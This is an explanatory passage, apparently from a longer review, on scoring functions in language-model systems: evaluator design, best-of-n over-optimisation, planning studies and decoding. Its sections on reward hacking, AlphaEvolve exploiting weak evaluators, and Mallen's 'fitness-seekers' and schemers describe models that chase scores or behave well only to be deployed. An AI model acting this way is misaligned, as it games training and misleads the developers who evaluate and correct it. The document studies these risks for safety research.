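The quality of the variation mattered too. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but each call cost so much less that it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder geometry problem, about Nikodym sets, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions. Some runs did better when they mixed in a weaker model, perhaps because this led to more varied proposals.

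Google made AlphaEvolve generally available as a commercial product in July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Open-source versions also exist, and one of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. *AdaEvolve* (2026), which leaves the model's weights unchanged, distinguishes systems of this kind from newer ones, such as ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, that also train the model during the search. These newer systems use the same score to select programs and to update the model's weights.

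### Who writes the fitness function

The user of AlphaEvolve normally writes the evaluator, and the language model has no part in calculating the score. According to Google Cloud's customer guide, *Quantify the optimization target*, the customer runs the evaluator on their own computers, and AlphaEvolve sends it programs and receives scores. The guide advises against using a language model's ratings as the live score because they are slow, noisy and easy to exploit.

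If a customer can recognise a better result but can't write a formula for it, the guide recommends having an expert compare pairs of outputs and fitting a logistic regression to the expert's choices. Developers train reward models the same way, but with a neural network in place of this much simpler function.

Small mistakes in the score can redirect the whole search. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* gives the example of evolving a program to play matches. Counting only wins leaves many programs tied, so the guide suggests adding a small bonus for points:

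score = matches won + w × ( points scored / points possible )

Suppose one program wins three matches with 40% of the points and another wins two with 90%. If w is 0.5, the scores are 3.2 and 2.45, and the better program is ahead. If w is 5, the scores are 5 and 6.5, and the search favours programs that collect points and lose matches. The guide therefore requires w to be less than 1.

How much work it takes to supply a fitness function depends on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up each problem in a few hours or less, but most of their problems already came with a number to maximise. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that these experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. In such cases, much of the scientific work goes into the fitness function.

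Language models can write the fitness function as well. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) built a system in which some GPT-5.2 agents design programs and another writes the objectives used to judge them. The programs solve 3-SAT problems, which involve setting each variable to true or false so that every condition in a long list holds. The agents wrote 42 objectives for 414 designs. The system combined the objectives' rankings of the designs, giving more weight to objectives whose rankings agreed with the rest.

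The combined ranking produced a solver that needed about 655,000 steps on problems with 2,560 variables, while a tuned standard solver had not solved half of them after 25 million. But a single objective chosen in advance produced an even faster solver, at 497,000 steps. A second run with that objective reached only 640 variables, so with so few runs it is hard to say which approach is better. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if most of the objectives share a mistake, their agreement will reinforce it.

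### Selecting too hard

When a score is imperfect, selecting harder for it can eventually make the results worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 30% of the time, an ordinary wrong answer 69% of the time, and 1% of the time a wrong answer that happens to fool the reward model into giving it the top score. Best-of-n returns a correct answer if the samples include at least one correct answer and none that fools the reward model. That has a probability of 0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ:

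| Samples | Correct answer returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 30 | 74% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% |

This is reward hacking, but the model isn't trying to fool anyone. It wrote the misleading answer once in a hundred attempts, the same rate as before, and the selection program chose that answer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they selected answers more strongly with a small model, the large model's score for those answers first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the curve had the form a·d − b·d², where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b), and stronger selection beyond that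 point lowers it.

Faria and Smith found the same pattern in 2025. They used best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with Llama 3.1 8B generating up to 4,096 answers per problem and a reward model trained for the task scoring them. As the number of answers grew, the error rate fell at first and later rose. It began to rise sooner with a general-purpose reward model and a different language model.

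They explain this by showing that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n approximates the reward-tilted distribution with a β that shrinks as n grows. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives a β of about 0.62 for 16 samples and 0.32 for 1,024. Generating more samples therefore has the same effect as reducing the penalty for moving away from the original model.

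Their alternative, QAlign, fixes β in advance and uses extra computation to sample more accurately from that one distribution. It starts with an ordinary answer, picks a random position in it and has the model rewrite everything from there on. It then accepts the new version with probability

min( 1, e^((new reward − old reward)/β) × old length / new length )

When β is 1 and both versions are the same length, QAlign always accepts a version that scores higher and has a 37% chance of accepting one that scores a point lower. After many repetitions, the answers follow the tilted distribution. QAlign then takes a majority vote among them, or uses word overlap for open-ended text.

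If ordinary wrong answers in the example above get a reward of 0, correct ones 1 and misleading ones 2, then with a β of 1 the tilted distribution has 52% correct answers and 4.7% misleading ones. These proportions stay the same however long QAlign runs, and a majority vote will almost always find the correct answer.

Faria and Smith compared the methods on five benchmarks, using Tülu 3 8B and 1,024 samples per question:

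| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.5 |
| Majority vote, no reward model | 62.3 |
| QAlign | 67.1 |
| Majority vote after DPO training | 65.6 |

Much of QAlign's lead over best-of-n probably comes from voting, since voting without a reward model already beats best-of-n by 8.8 points. The reward model and the new sampling method add another 4.8 points. QAlign's lead over DPO is less secure, because DPO scored slightly higher on three of the five benchmarks and most of QAlign's advantage came from TruthfulQA.

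Over-optimisation doesn't require a learned reward model. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit evaluators that checked a condition only at certain points, when it was supposed to hold everywhere. In the 3-SAT project, the objective chosen in advance extrapolated from small problems to large ones. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to their whole collection, a design tested on at most 320 variables ranked second, while one that had solved problems with 1,810 variables ranked sixth. The combined ranking put the first design 172nd.

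### Training a model for selection

If developers know that a program will select among a model's outputs, they can train the model for that selection. Suppose one model always writes a 5-point answer, while another writes a 10-point answer 30% of the time and a worthless one otherwise. The first averages 5 points and the second averages 3, so ordinary reward training would favour the first. With best-of-4 and an accurate reward model, the first still scores 5, but the second averages 7.6 because it has a 76% chance of writing at least one 10-point answer in four attempts.

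*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a training method. It shows that the best model for a given selection procedure is also the best model for ordinary training with a KL penalty, provided that developers first transform the reward in the right way. The method scores each answer by the share of the reference model's answers that it beats. For best-of-n, it then stretches the top of that scale, so that a rise from 90% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 40% to 49%. To guard against an attacker who tries many times and keeps the most harmful answer, it stretches the bottom instead.

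The selection program then influences the weights before it has selected anything. A model trained this way may do worse when asked for a single answer, as the second model in the example would. So it can be misleading to judge a network separately from the system it was trained for.

### What the network contributes

In all these systems, the fitness function is an actual piece of code, and changing it changes the system's outputs. Without the evaluator, AlphaEvolve would have no basis for keeping one program over another, but its language model would respond to any given prompt as before. The same model could write travel plans for Mind Evolution and answer questions in a chatbot. If the chatbot generates only one answer to each question, no outside program is selecting among answers, so on this view there is no fitness function.

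However, unlike random mutation, the language model uses information about what scores well, even though it generates each token by the usual loop. Mind Evolution puts the evaluator's criticisms in the prompt, and they helped a great deal. AlphaEvolve can include the scores too. Google Cloud recommends rescaling them to a range such as 0 to 100, because the model may not distinguish 0.0000001 from 0.00000001. When Georgiev and colleagues added to the prompt that a certain size of Nikodym set was possible, AlphaEvolve soon found much better constructions, with the same goal and no change to the weights.

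The network can also do part of the evaluator's job. In Mind Evolution's island resets, the program first takes the 15 plans with the highest fitness, and the same language model that wrote the plans then chooses 5 good ones that differ substantially from each other. This shows that a network trained to produce text can also compare candidates when prompted to. The selection happens in a separate run with different instructions, so it doesn't show that the model was judging its plans while it wrote them.

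## The view that a trained network can learn to pursue a score

Deleting the reward model after training removes one fitness function, but the network may already have learned to compute another. Gwern Branwen gives the clearest argument that this can happen, in reply to Turner's claim that trained agents do not pursue reward. The argument uses a network far simpler than a language model.

### A network that learns to switch levers

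The network with no memory keeps choosing the left lever after the levers swap. Branwen contrasts it with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next and also receives the results of its earlier pulls as input. The recurrent network is trained by the same method, with many swaps during training. Its weights are then frozen. When the levers swap again, it picks the wrong lever a few times, say five, and then changes to the other one.

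Suppose the better lever pays out 70% of the time and the worse one 30%, so a single failure could be bad luck. A failure is 2.33 times as likely on the worse lever as on the better one (0.7/0.3). If the network starts out 98% sure that the left lever is still better, the odds of a swap are 1 to 49, and each failure on the left multiplies them by 2.33. The probability of a swap rises from 2% to 5%, 10%, 21%, 38% and, after the fifth failure, 59%, at which point the right lever has the higher expected reward. A network that switches for this reason is working out which lever will score better as it chooses.

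The training rule, a policy gradient, has no model of the levers and doesn't look ahead. But it strengthens whatever in the network led to the better choices, and here that includes using the record of past pulls. If the levers swap every 50 pulls, a network that always chooses left gets a reward on half of its pulls. A network that takes ten pulls to notice each swap, and makes no other mistakes, gets a reward on 62% of its pulls. Training therefore pushes the weights towards using the record. Evolution, which also doesn't plan, similarly produced people who plan their moves in Go.

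We can't determine from the training method alone whether the trained network pursues reward. Even a method with no model of the environment, the kind Turner analysed, can produce a network that learns such a model.

The example depends on the network receiving its past rewards as input, which doesn't happen in usual language model training. But a language model takes its whole context as input, and anyone can put scores there.

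Branwen also points out that a much simpler rule, "change levers after five failures in a row", could replace the calculation. This rule behaves almost identically but represents no probabilities or expected rewards. The two differ when conditions change. If the levers began to pay out 95% and 5% of the time, each failure would multiply the odds of a swap by 19, and two failures would make a swap 88% likely. A network that tracked the payout rates would switch after two failures, while the fixed rule would still switch after five.

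### Learned optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective the system itself represents. A training program is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches for weights with a low loss or a high reward. If the network it produces is also an optimiser, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimiser. A mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the one used in training.

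A network that works out the expected reward of each lever and picks the higher one arguably meets this definition, although there is little to search with only two levers. The rule about five failures doesn't meet it, even if it gets just as much reward. Good training results are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to optimise.

A network could also have some of the abilities needed to pursue a score without having all of them. A chess commentator looks several moves ahead and estimates which side is winning, but doesn't choose any moves. In the same way, a language model might represent a word it will write later, or how likely its answer is to be right. Neither ability would show that the model chooses tokens because they raise its estimate of being right. Experiments on language models have mostly tested one of these abilities at a time.

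### Scores in the prompt

In the closest counterpart to the lever experiment, called in-context reinforcement learning, a language model's prompt contains its earlier attempts and their scores. Llama, Qwen and Gemini models learned to classify text this way.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tried it on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). GPT-4.1 wrote each solution step by step, and a separate call to GPT-4.1 then rated each step from 0 (24 was now out of reach) to 3 (success was certain). The next prompt contained all the earlier attempts with their ratings, along with an instruction to try something different or, in alternate rounds, to give the best answer based on the highest-scoring attempts.

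Given 50 attempts at each of 100 problems, the model solved 90% of the problems. Best-of-n solved 49%, even with a perfect checker to select the answers. The model did worse when the researchers set every rating to zero, and when they asked only for different answers and showed no ratings. Simply trying many different answers therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. With Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode, the method solved 80% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its earlier answers in words, solved 83%.

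Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, doubt that the scores usually help the model much. They tested models on programming problems and on ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. When they flipped the scores, so that the prompt labelled the best attempts as the worst, the model still did clearly better than with no earlier attempts. It did about as well with random scores, or with no scores, as with true ones.

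In those runs, each new attempt joined the prompt, so different scores could lead to different attempts. To avoid this, Kwon and colleagues gave six models fixed sets of five earlier programs and changed only the scores. They compared 360 combinations of a model and a programming problem. In 213 of them, earlier programs with true scores brought no improvement. In 133, they brought an improvement, but flipped or random scores did at least as well. True scores beat both alternatives in only 14. Ties counted against the true scores, so this count could miss a weak effect.

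Closer study of one model, Qwen-3.5-9B, suggests that it was largely copying. It reproduced one of the ten programs in its prompt in 34% of its answers, compared with 16% when it had not seen them. Showing it the worst program raised the rate at which it wrote that program from 0.7% to 3.1%, and adding the program's low score only reduced the rate to 2.5%. Adding the best program's high score raised its rate from 1.8% to 3.0%. Both scores changed the rates in the right direction, but moving the best program to the end of the list had a larger effect, raising its rate to 13.2%. Scrambling the earlier attempts did little harm, provided that they were real attempts at the same task.

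Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-range models, none that they knew to have more than 100 billion weights. The Game of 24 ratings also carry more information, because they mark the step where a solution went wrong, while a program gets one score for the share of tests it passes. The instructions are a less likely explanation, because Kwon and colleagues found similar results whether they told the model to explore, exploit its best attempts or reason about the scores.

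The more favourable result is good evidence that a network with frozen weights can use a score to choose better answers. But even in that case, somebody asked the model to improve its score, so the result leaves open whether a model does this without being asked.

### Preparing for later tokens

The training signal in next-token prediction extends beyond the next token. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, stores intermediate results at every token, which it can use at later tokens. The loss at the tenth token therefore depends partly on what the network computed at the third, and backpropagation adjusts that earlier computation to improve the later prediction.

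In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tried to measure how much models take advantage of this. They distinguished two reasons why stored results might help later. In "pre-caching", the network computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In "breadcrumbs", what the network computes for the next token also happens to help later. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models by removing the part of the gradient that runs from a later token's loss back to earlier positions. A myopic model can still read its stored results, but training never encourages it to prepare them for later.

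The first experiment used a task that should require pre-caching. At some positions, the right output was a sum of ten sines, each of a multiple of one of the previous ten inputs. A small network struggles to calculate ten sines at once, but it can easily calculate one at each position and store it. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to do this, even when only 1% of positions required the sum. Adjusted for how often the sum was needed, their loss never exceeded 0.096. The myopic models had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26.

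Predicting English text required much less preparation. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights reached a cross-entropy loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could use only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so access to earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model kept 94% of that benefit. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models from the Pythia family, but the largest model Wu and colleagues tested had only 2.8 billion weights.

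### Planning a rhyme

Storing a sine value for later is very different from choosing words to reach a goal. Rhyming couplets are a better test, because a good poet often picks the last word of a line early and builds the rest of the line around it.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a feature for "rabbit" (a pattern of activity inside the network that represents the word) controlled the rhyme and helped produce the line leading up to it. When the Anthropic researchers altered such features, both the final word and the words before it changed.

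The intervention makes this good evidence of planning. Researchers can often train a small program, called a probe, to read a future word from a network's activity. But Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could also predict the future output of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which requires no planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes places in the network where a probe can detect the coming rhyme from places where swapping in activity from a different rhyme redirects the output.

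Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The network must contain a representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the network to write a suitable lead-up, which they call backward planning. They tested for both in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights.

In the simplest test, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The model with 14 billion weights got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely in cases that a model had got right, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases it had got wrong.

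Part of this effect could have come from a simple association between "accountant" and "an". To check, the researchers froze the rest of the network's features so that the planning features could influence the output only directly. The effect became much weaker, which suggests that the planned word normally acts through other features that select the article. In a similar test, smaller models represented that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so representing the later word wasn't enough by itself to make the earlier word agree with it.

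Couplets were harder, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound, the larger models used the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which showed forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the final word from each second line and steered the model towards the new rhyme again. The model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after the line written for it than after the original line. It seemed to begin the second line with little planning and, near the end, look back for the rhyme sound. In a minority of couplets, though, the largest model had a feature for a specific word slightly before writing it, such as one for "night" before it wrote "in the night".

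Other studies of smaller models report somewhat different results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, again from experiments that steered them towards particular rhymes and answers. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that models mostly prepare for the next few tokens but look further ahead after training on tasks that require it.

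Training can also fail to produce lookahead when a task needs it. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, tested models on finding a path through a star-shaped graph. Several branches lead away from the start, and only one reaches the goal. After the first step, the path follows the chosen branch, so only the first step is hard. Models trained in the ordinary way found the right path 50% of the time with 2 branches, 20% with 5 and 5% with 20, the same as random guessing would achieve.

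During training, the model always sees the correct path up to the current point, so it can predict nearly every step by following its current branch and gets little practice at working back from the goal. Thankaraj and colleagues inserted part of the later path before the first step in some training examples. Accuracy then rose to 100% in all three cases, even when the model generated paths in the ordinary way. The network could therefore produce the far-sighted logits that Blondel and colleagues' theorem allows, but it had not learned to do so through ordinary training.

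*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann et al., 2026) describes a model that, at selected points, predicts several steps ahead internally before it outputs a token. This lookahead raised its accuracy on full-size Sudoku puzzles from 12.5% to 35.5%.

Reinforcement learning may encourage planning more than pretraining does. In pretraining, if the model predicts "a" where the text has "an", its next prediction is still based on "an", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but did not test, that models trained on their own output face more pressure to plan, since an early mistake can spoil the rest of the answer.

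A plan in this sense need not involve a score. The "rabbit" feature represents a possible last word for the line, but a network could select "rabbit" because it is a likely rhyme for "grab it", without rating how good the finished couplet would be.

### Estimates of success

Language models can estimate their chances of success when someone asks, as GPT-4.1 did in the Game of 24. Its ratings affected later attempts because a program copied them into the next prompt. The whole system looked ahead, estimated success and acted on the estimate, but this took several runs of the network and some ordinary code.

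An estimate that a model makes and uses within a single run is harder to find. The classifier in *Latent Thinking Optimization* could predict reward from a model's activations, but this did not show whether the model itself used that information. Song and colleagues looked for signs of reward processing in attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a transformer draws on. They gave Qwen3-32B a set of earlier pieces of creative writing, each with a score of 1 or 10. In 597 of the 2,048 heads they examined (29%, against the 5% expected by chance), the score had a statistically significant relationship with how much the head attended to the writing. Some heads attended more to the high-scoring pieces and others to the low-scoring ones.

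This is suggestive, but the scores were already in the prompt, and reading a score is easier than estimating one. A head that favoured recent text could also appear to favour high scores if the better pieces tended to come later in the prompt. Song and colleagues report correlations, so the result doesn't establish that these heads affected what the model wrote.

A stronger test would be to find an internal estimate of success, raise or lower it, and see whether the model chooses differently, as Hanna and Ameisen did with planned words. The CoinRun agent didn't follow its critic's estimates of reward, which is a good reason to require this test.

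### Fitness-seekers

If training does produce a model that chooses actions because it expects them to raise its score, we would still need to know which score. In *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), published by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, Alex Mallen argues that discussion has focused too narrowly on reward.

Mallen starts from the chain of events that gives a pattern of thought influence over a released model. The pattern leads to actions, the actions earn reward, the training program uses the reward to strengthen the pattern, and the developers deploy the resulting model. He calls a model a "fitness-seeker" if it aims for influence in deployment or for something just before that in the chain. He describes three main versions.

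A reward-on-the-episode seeker is a model that pursues a high reward on the current episode. An episode is the set of actions that share a reward, which may be a single response or work from several conversations that developers score together. If a model writes an answer and then receives a separate reward for checking it, the writing and the checking are different episodes. A reward-on-the-episode seeker would then have no reason to protect the writing reward while checking.

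A return-on-the-action seeker cares about the number that reinforces one particular action. In basic policy-gradient training this is the return, which adds up the rewards from that point on and gives less weight to later ones:

return at step t = r(t) + γ · r(t+1) + γ² · r(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If the only reward comes at the end of a response and is not discounted, every action has the same return, and a model that seeks return behaves exactly like one that seeks reward on the episode.

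An action's return can differ from the whole response's score if developers also score individual actions. Suppose the second action can earn two extra points for itself by doing something that costs the whole response one point. A model that cares only about the return on its current action will take the extra points at the second step. At the first step, the same model would prefer that the second action not take them, because the first action shares the loss but gets none of the gain. Training would favour caring only about the current action's return, since it strengthens each action according to that action's own return. Mallen finds this kind of motivation less plausible when an action is a single token, because the network can do only limited computation for each one.

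A deployment influence seeker tries to be the model that is used after release, even if this means earning less reward. If breaking a rule in a test would earn a high reward but lead the developers to discard the model, it would obey the rule, whereas a model that pursued only reward on the episode would break it. Mallen thinks selection could favour the influence seeker because developers don't judge models by reward alone. They also run evaluations, retrain models that misbehave and decide which version to release. If they repeatedly remove models that visibly pursue reward, a model that behaves well in order to be deployed may survive.

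The argument for all three rests partly on simplicity. "Get a high score" applies to a maths problem, a computer program and a condolence note, so training can strengthen the same motivation in every task. Mallen contrasts this with a schemer, a model that seeks a high score only as a means to some long-term goal. A schemer needs extra reasoning to check whether a high score still serves that goal. If training never uses this check, it may fade or never develop, leaving a model that seeks the score for its own sake.

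Mallen says it is "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise. He presents his three versions as idealised cases and expects real motivations to be mixed, with blurred boundaries. Some training techniques may also allow a model with the motivations its developers intended to score nearly as well as a fitness-seeker.

Mallen's own account includes the main objection, which is that a "kludge" of narrower motivations could fit training just as well as a single desire for a high score. One habit might produce tidy code and another polite letters, and together they could earn as much reward as a fitness-seeker. Performance in training can't distinguish the two, so the outcome depends on which is easier for networks to learn. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the right, and in Branwen's example, the rule "change levers after five failures" would have satisfied the training program.

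Varied training makes some habits less reliable, as it did in CoinRun. Developers now train language models on a wide range of tasks, which strengthens the case that the models learn a goal that applies to all of them. Getting a high score is one such goal, but "do what the user asked" is also simple and general, and it will fit training well wherever the scoring is accurate.

A fitness-seeker need not calculate its score at every step. Mallen notes that a model that seeks return could rely mostly on stored habits, provided that it behaves in new situations as though it wanted a high return. Such a model might not satisfy Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, which requires an internal search. It would differ from a kludge in how it behaves when following a familiar habit would not earn a high score.

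## Whether more probable text is better text

Greedy choice and beam search rank possible continuations by probability, so probability is the obvious candidate for a fitness function that operates while a model writes. If probability measured how good a text is, searching harder for probable text would produce better text, but translation researchers who tried this in 2019 found nearly the opposite.

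### Blank translations

Beam search keeps only a few partial translations at a time, so it can miss the most probable one. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a search that always finds it. The search starts with the translation that beam search found and explores the alternatives token by token. Every extra token makes a translation less probable, so the search can safely abandon a partial translation once it is less probable than the most probable complete one found so far.

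They ran this search on 2,169 English news sentences, using a model that translates into German. The BLEU score measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Blank translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was blank for more than half of the sentences. Greedy choice and beam search produced decent German only because they failed to find these blank translations. Wider beams missed the most probable translation less often, but their BLEU scores fell because the translations became too short. A larger and better model still assigned the highest probability to a blank translation for 25.8% of the sentences.

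This can happen even when the model gives the blank translation a low probability. Suppose it gives a blank a probability of 1 in 10,000 and gives each token of a good translation a probability of 0.6. A 15-token translation then has a probability of 0.6¹⁵, or 0.00047, which is higher than the blank's. A 20-token translation has a probability of 0.000037, which is lower. For a long sentence, probability is also divided among many good wordings, while the blank has only one form. In the experiment, the most probable translation was blank for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens.

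Comparing only translations of the same length removes most of the problem. On the 48% of sentences where this slower search was feasible, beam search scored 37.0. Exact search also scored 37.0 when it had to match the length of beam search's translation, and 37.9 when it had to match the length of the human translation. Exact search was therefore no longer worse than beam search, but it was better only when given the human translation's length.

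### Typical sequences

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, but Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put more of the blame on searching for the single most probable output, which can be very unlike what a model usually produces.

A biased coin has the same property. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they have a probability of 8%. About 97% of runs contain between 50 and 70 heads.

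Information theory calls a sequence typical if its average log-probability is close to minus the entropy. The entropy of one flip of this coin is 0.673. A sequence with 60 heads has an average log-probability of −0.673 per flip, so it is typical. The most probable sequence is all heads, but its average is −0.511, so it is not typical. Judging the coin by that sequence would lead someone to conclude that it never lands tails. As sequences get longer, the typical ones take up nearly all of the probability.

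Eikema and Aziz checked whether translation models behave like this. They trained six models to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, and drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence. Depending on the model, 7.2% to 29.1% of the sentences held back from the training data got at least one blank translation, and those sentences averaged 1.2 blanks per 1,000 translations. The random translations also resembled human ones in length and word choice, usually more closely than beam search output did.

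Typical translations scored lower than those from beam search, though. On the held-back sentences, a single random translation averaged 25.9 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation, while beam search averaged 29.4. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the sample most similar to the others, reached 30.2 with 30 samples. On the standard test sets, its lead over beam search narrowed to 28.8 against 28.6.

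A program that picked the best of 30 random samples by comparing them with the human translation would have scored 34.8 on the held-back sentences. The models could therefore produce better translations than beam search found, but picking them out required a score other than probability.

### Errors that perfect training would keep

Typicality alone can't explain why the most probable translation is so often bad, because no sequence of coin flips is better than another. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, point to small amounts of repetitive junk in the training text. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally likely good translations, but a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of 10 equally common stock errors instead. Each good translation then has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each error has probability ε/10, so a good translation is the most probable output as long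 as ε is below one third.

Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ good ways to write the abstract of a scientific paper. One of the stock errors will be the most probable output unless ε is below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. Better training can't fix this, because a perfectly trained model reproduces the frequencies in its training text, including those of the errors.

Scattered mistakes have the opposite effect. If writers misspell one word in ten at random, a model that matches them perfectly will produce 100-word stories with ten misspellings on average, and only about one story in 38,000 will have none. (The figure of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ that Yoshida and colleagues give for a clean story is the chance of misspelling every word.) The most probable story has no misspellings, because the most likely spelling of each word is the correct one. So searching for probable text removes scattered mistakes, while random sampling almost never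 produces a rare stock error.

Yoshida and colleagues also used an exact search to find the most probable response of LLaMA-7B, a base model, to each of 1,000 instructions. That response was blank for 70.7% of them. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was blank for 16% and 7.7%. Most of the instructions for which the base model's most probable response was not blank were factual questions with a single answer. For the fine-tuned models, the most probable response was blank mainly when the request was open-ended.

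As in the earlier translation study, fixing the output length helped. The researchers tested this with a translation model and a story-writing model, on outputs of up to 12 tokens. The most probable output of a given length was nearly always fluent, as long as a complete sentence could fit in that length.

### Repetition

Repetition is another problem in longer texts. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million weights, continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They generated 5,000 passages with each decoding rule and counted a passage as repetitive if the same phrase appeared at least three times at its end.

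They also measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average cross-entropy loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means more probable text.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy choice | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
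| Top-k with k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-p with p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% |

These perplexities correspond to a cross-entropy loss of 0.41 per token for greedy decoding and 2.52 for human writing. If lower cross-entropy meant a fitter text, a passage that repeats one sentence about stranded whales would be much fitter than a news report about them. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rises each time it appears, so a loop becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts. Wider beams produced less repetition, but largely because the passages were shorter.

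Plain sampling, by contrast, produced text that rarely repeated itself but often made no sense. The sampled text had nearly twice the perplexity of human text, whereas the two would have been about equal if GPT-2's probabilities had matched human writing exactly. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that each get slightly too much probability. Each is rarely chosen, but over 200 tokens the model is likely to pick several, and each one makes the context stranger.

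They designed top-p sampling to cut off these tokens, and its text was about as probable as human writing. On a measure that combines human judgements with variety, top-p scored 0.97 and plain sampling 0.67 (higher is better). In this experiment, very low and very high probability were both warning signs of poor text.

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid saying what the reader already expects. If so, a better model would still give its highest probabilities to text that people would find too obvious to write. This is a conjecture, but it fits the low perplexity of the looping passages.

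### What happens when a program removes tokens

Removing the least probable tokens also changes the relative probabilities of the texts that remain. *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) shows this with a model continuing "The cat sat on" under top-k sampling with k = 2. The next word can be "a", with a probability of 0.1, or "the", with 0.3. The two permitted words after "a" each have a probability of 0.1, and those after "the" have 0.6 and 0.2. The model therefore gives the four possible endings probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.18 and 0.06, which add up to 0.26.

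One of the unlikely endings is "a fence". If the program rescaled whole sentences, this ending would get 0.01/0.26, or 0.038. Top-k sampling instead rescales at each step, so "a" gets 0.25, "fence" gets 0.5 and the ending gets 0.125, more than three times as much. This happens because the permitted words after "a" together had only a fifth of the probability, so rescaling multiplied them by five, while those after "the" had four fifths and were multiplied by only 1.25. Rescaling at each step therefore favours texts that pass through steps where the program discards a lot of probability.

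Kempton and Burrell extend the optimisation account of decoding from single tokens to whole texts. They prove that top-k and top-p each produce the distribution over permitted texts with the highest value of

entropy + average log-probability + average of log( 1 / product of the probability kept at each step )

The last term, which comes from the rescaling, favours text that passes through uncertain places. Nobody wanted this, but the decoding rule maximises the term along with the others. Rescaling whole texts would remove it, but that takes far too much computation for ordinary use.

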